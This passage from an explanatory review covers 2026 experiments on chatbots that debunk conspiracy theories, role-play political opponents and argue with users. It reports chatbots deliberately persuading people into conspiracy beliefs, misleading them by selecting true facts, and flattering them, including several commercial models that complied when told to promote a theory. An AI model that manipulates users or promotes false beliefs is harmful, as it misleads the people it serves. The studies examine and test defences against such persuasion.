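Only the last version differed detectably from the first. In it, the chatbot still said the theory was false but turned to stories and feelings, such as asking believers in a 9/11 conspiracy to think about the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions. This version removed facts, reasoning and sources together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. The experiment could also reliably detect only differences of at least about six or seven points, and the chatbot's tone may have a smaller effect than that.

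In a second experiment, 903 people used GPT-5.2. Belief in their theory fell by 14.6 points after a full conversation, 11.8 after a single message tailored to the person's reasons, and 1.4 after a chat about something else. The single message was about 79% as effective as the full conversation, so one good answer may have most of the effect of a long argument. Average belief was still 66 out of 100 after the full conversation. But 23% of those who had initially thought their theory more likely true than false thought it more likely false afterward.

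### Speaking for the other side

People can also be wrong about what their opponents think. In *Synthetic Contact with AI Reduces Cross-Partisan Animosity*, Lira Luttges, Castelo and colleagues (2026) asked 500 American partisans to guess how a typical member of the other party would answer six questions about buying environmentally friendly products. Democrats underestimated Republicans' support so much that they thought the typical Republican opposed such products. Republicans' guesses about Democrats were much more accurate.

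Each participant then spent ten minutes asking GPT-4o about environmental policy. The chatbot had instructions to answer as a typical member of the other party. Afterwards, participants' guesses were 0.39 points more accurate on a five-point scale (d = 0.46). Democrats improved more (d = 0.71) than Republicans (d = 0.22) because their first guesses were less accurate. Everyone talked to the chatbot, so there was no control group to show how much guesses would have improved just from thinking about the questions again.

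The chatbot exaggerated both parties' positions. Speaking as a Republican, it scored 3.08 on the environmental questions, while real Republicans averaged 3.73. Speaking as a Democrat, it scored 4.58, while real Democrats averaged 4.15. It still helped Democrats because their own guesses were further off. Someone who already understood the other party well could end up with a less accurate view of it.

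Later experiments had control groups, but they measured feelings and behaviour instead of accuracy. Among 679 Democrats, those who had talked to a Republican chatbot rated Republicans' warmth at 29 out of 100. The rating was 17 in both control groups, one of which had argued with a chatbot about cats and dogs while the other had played Space Invaders. In another experiment, 1,069 people chose between talking to a real political opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for three minutes. After five minutes with a chatbot that spoke for the other party, 67% chose to talk to the opponent, compared with 61% after a chat about cats and dogs.

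### Allies who disagree and opponents who agree

Kim, Seckin and colleagues (2026), in *Challenging Partisan Expectations Reduces Political Polarization*, suspected that political conversations change little when they go as expected. A Democrat who hears a Republican disagree with her learns nothing new about Republicans. To test this, they had 1,983 Americans discuss an issue of their choice with a GPT-4.1 chatbot that presented itself as a Democrat or a Republican and either agreed or disagreed with them.

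The main measure was how much warmer people felt towards their own party than towards the other. This gap averaged 47.5 points at the start. The table compares three of the chatbots with the fourth, an ally that agreed with the user.

| Chatbot | Gap in warmth (points) | Satisfaction (five-point scale) | Willingness to talk again (five-point scale) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ally who disagrees | −3.1 | −0.80 | −0.23 |
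| Opponent who agrees | −5.3 | −0.28 | −0.63 |
| Opponent who disagrees | −3.0 | −0.71 | −0.82 |

Both surprising chatbots narrowed the gap between people's feelings towards the two parties. The opponent chatbot that agreed with users did so by making them feel warmer towards the other party. The ally chatbot that disagreed with users did so mainly by making them feel colder towards their own party, which may not be an improvement. The effect of the opponent chatbot that disagreed with users disappeared when Kim and colleagues counted only people who had correctly identified the chatbot's position.

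None of the conversations noticeably changed people's own positions on the issue. The agreeing opponent had the largest effect on hostility, but it repeated people's own opinions to them, so it did little to widen the range of arguments they heard. It made them think the other party was closer to their view, but Kim and colleagues did not check whether this belief was accurate. A chatbot that invents agreeable opponents could replace one misconception about the other party with another.

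### Making the user argue

In classrooms, students who argue against their own position often become less polarised. In *Dialogue Design Shapes the Intergroup Attitudinal Effects of AI-Assisted Political Argumentation*, Zhu, Naqvi and colleagues (2026) expected the same to happen with a chatbot. They had 469 Americans argue with GPT-5.1 about issues such as postal voting. Half defended their own view and half argued against it, while the chatbot always took the opposite side. Another 58 people wrote an essay alone.

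The people who defended their own view became less hostile to those who disagreed with them than the devil's advocates did (d = 0.21), and their opinions moved further towards the other side (d = 0.20). This is probably because they had to listen to the chatbot's opposing arguments, whereas the devil's advocates heard a fluent case for what they already believed. About 17% of the devil's advocates also failed to argue their assigned side.

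Zhu and colleagues compared debates, in which the chatbot tried to win, with discussions, in which it looked for common ground. The format made no detectable difference to people defending their own view, but people playing devil's advocate became less hostile after a discussion than after a debate (d = 0.26). Debating a chatbot that argues for the user's real opinion may be the worst combination, because the chatbot attacks the unfamiliar case while the user is still trying to build it.

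Arguing with the chatbot changed people's opinions more than writing an essay did if they defended their own view (d = 0.43). It had no such advantage for people who played devil's advocate, and they felt less understanding of the other side than devil's advocates who wrote essays. These comparisons are uncertain because few people wrote essays.

### What the effective designs had in common

The content of the conversation seems to matter more than its tone. Evidence and reasoning accounted for most of the effect on conspiracy beliefs, and people who defended their own view heard more opposing arguments than the devil's advocates did. Lira Luttges and colleagues had a language model rate the conversations in their study. The biggest difference was that the chatbots speaking for opponents said more that contradicted stereotypes than the cats-and-dogs chatbot did, and they were not consistently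 friendlier.

The agreeing opponent is an exception, since it reduced hostility without arguing against the user. Hostility is also a different outcome from belief. Evidence can change what people believe about a subject, but their feelings about the other party may depend more on who appears to be speaking. No experiment has compared all these designs on the same people and outcomes.

The effects also differed in how long they lasted.

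| Conversation | Effect straight afterwards | Effect later |
|---|---|---|
| Against a conspiracy theory (2024) | Belief fell by 0.79 to 1.15 standard deviations | Little changed after two months |
| With a chatbot speaking for Republicans | Democrats' warmth 9.8 points higher than in the control group | 1.0 point higher after a week, which could be chance |
| With an opponent who agrees | Gap in warmth 5.3 points smaller than with an agreeing ally | No significant difference after at least four weeks |
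| Defending one's own view | Hostility fell | Hostility on a new issue was no lower two weeks later |

This may be because news and social media keep renewing people's dislike of the other party, while few people hear new arguments for their particular conspiracy theory. A specific counterargument may also be easier to remember than a pleasant impression.

Two smaller effects did last or appear later. After at least four weeks, people who had talked to a disagreeing ally still saw their own party as further from their view than did people who had talked to an agreeing one. Their sense that their own side was united had weakened. Zhu and colleagues found that devil's advocates became slightly better at taking other people's perspectives between the two sessions (d = 0.17). That analysis was not planned, and the comparison group had ten people, so the result needs another test.

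### The objection from persuasion

People can change their minds without broadening their views. A student who switches sides in the growth debate may know no more than before. A chatbot that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory could presumably also persuade them to believe one.

Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, showed that a chatbot can raise belief in conspiracy theories as well as lower it. Across four experiments, 3,996 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a chatbot. A version of GPT-4o without safeguards raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and lowered it by 12.1 when it argued against. The standard version was about as effective in both directions. People thought the chatbot that promoted the theory gave stronger arguments and more new information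 than the one that debunked it, and considered the two about equally unbiased.

Developers can partly address this by making chatbots less effective at promoting a theory than at arguing against it. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief by 4.6 points when told to promote the theory, but still lowered belief by 11.0 points when told to argue against it. This was partly because the chatbot refused to promote the theory, or ended up arguing against it, in about 15% of conversations. In a later experiment, GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theory even when told to promote it, and belief fell by 14 points. But Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 generally complied and raised belief by 16 to 23 points.

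Corrections also worked. After people learned that the chatbot had misled them and a second conversation rebutted its false claims, their belief fell below where it had started. Outside an experiment, however, nobody corrects a chatbot's false claims minutes later. The accuracy instruction also didn't remove the whole effect, because a chatbot can mislead people by selecting true facts, as the truthful chatbot did in Chandra and colleagues' simulations.

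Warnings may help too. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with chatbots instructed to change their views. A short notice that chatbots can be prompted to persuade and may emphasise one side cut the change in attitudes by about 48%, without significantly reducing general trust in AI. Warnings about sycophancy had much less effect in Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues' experiment, perhaps because people more readily resist a chatbot that contradicts them than one that takes their side.

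A warning that protects people from manipulation might also make them ignore good counterarguments. Orchinik and Rand did not test this possibility. *Just the Facts* found that telling people about the chatbot's aim did not detectably weaken its effect, which is somewhat reassuring.

A chatbot can also widen people's views without persuading them. The version that only informed people reduced conspiracy beliefs about as much as the version that tried to persuade them. The chatbots that spoke for the other party taught people what their opponents thought. A Democrat can learn that many Republicans care about the environment without becoming a Republican. Researchers could therefore measure widening by testing whether people can state the other side's case accurately, instead of counting how many change sides.

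### Whether people would choose to be challenged

A chatbot that challenges people can't widen their views if they avoid it. Participants in all these experiments were doing a task that researchers had set, but when people in Ibrahim and colleagues' test had a choice, most picked the agreeable chatbot. Kim and colleagues' participants were most satisfied with the ally that agreed with them and most willing to talk to it again.

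People mind a chatbot opponent less than a human one. Lira Luttges and colleagues offered 608 partisans a series of choices between discussing immigration with an opponent for three minutes and reflecting on their own death for a varying number of minutes. On average, people considered the conversation as unpleasant as 9.7 minutes of reflection if the opponent was human and 5.1 minutes if it was a chatbot. That makes a chatbot a promising substitute for a conversation people would otherwise avoid. In practice, though, users can choose a chatbot that agrees with them, and the study doesn't show that they would prefer one that argues.

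It may work better to challenge people's views as part of something they already want from a chatbot. In Song and colleagues' study, students trusted the balanced chatbot at least as much as the agreeing one, although fewer changed their minds than with the opposing chatbot. A single tailored message also succeeded, which suggests that an ordinary answer could include strong counterevidence without starting an argument. In the experiment that tested this message, 5.1% of people dropped out of the full conversation, compared with 0.8% of those who received only the message.

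### Several personas at once

In *Beyond the Monolithic Interface*, Ghosh and colleagues propose showing users several personas at the same time. Their mock-up has a Skeptic, an Optimist, a Fact Checker and a Philosopher. A user who asked whether coffee was bad for her heart would get a separate reply from each and have to weigh them herself. The same model would typically write all the replies, so developers wouldn't need to train a new one.

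The idea comes partly from online games such as *World of Warcraft*, where players with different roles each see part of a battle and have to share what they know. Ghosh and colleagues set out eight design choices, including how many personas to show, how much they should differ, and whether they appear side by side or one leads while the others dissent on request. Experience with games suggests using three to five personas, because people struggle to keep track of more.

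Who picks the personas may matter most. Users who choose their own could select only disagreement they find comfortable, while a company that chooses for them decides which views to include. The personas might also differ only in tone, since models tend to give similar answers. A model can also drift out of an assigned character within about eight turns.

Chatbots that present several voices can narrow users' views as well as widen them. Ghosh and colleagues cite an experiment in which a group of AI agents shifted people's opinions more than a single agent did. They treat this partly as support for their proposal, but it shows only that groups of agents are influential. If all four personas leaned the same way, users might mistake one model's opinion for a consensus.

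The proposal is a review of earlier work, and Ghosh and colleagues have not tested the interface on users. They call for direct comparisons with ordinary single-voice chatbots and for studies of long-term use, in which people might tire of comparing replies or learn to ignore the Skeptic. A comparison with a single balanced answer would be just as useful, because one answer can also present several arguments and takes less effort to read.
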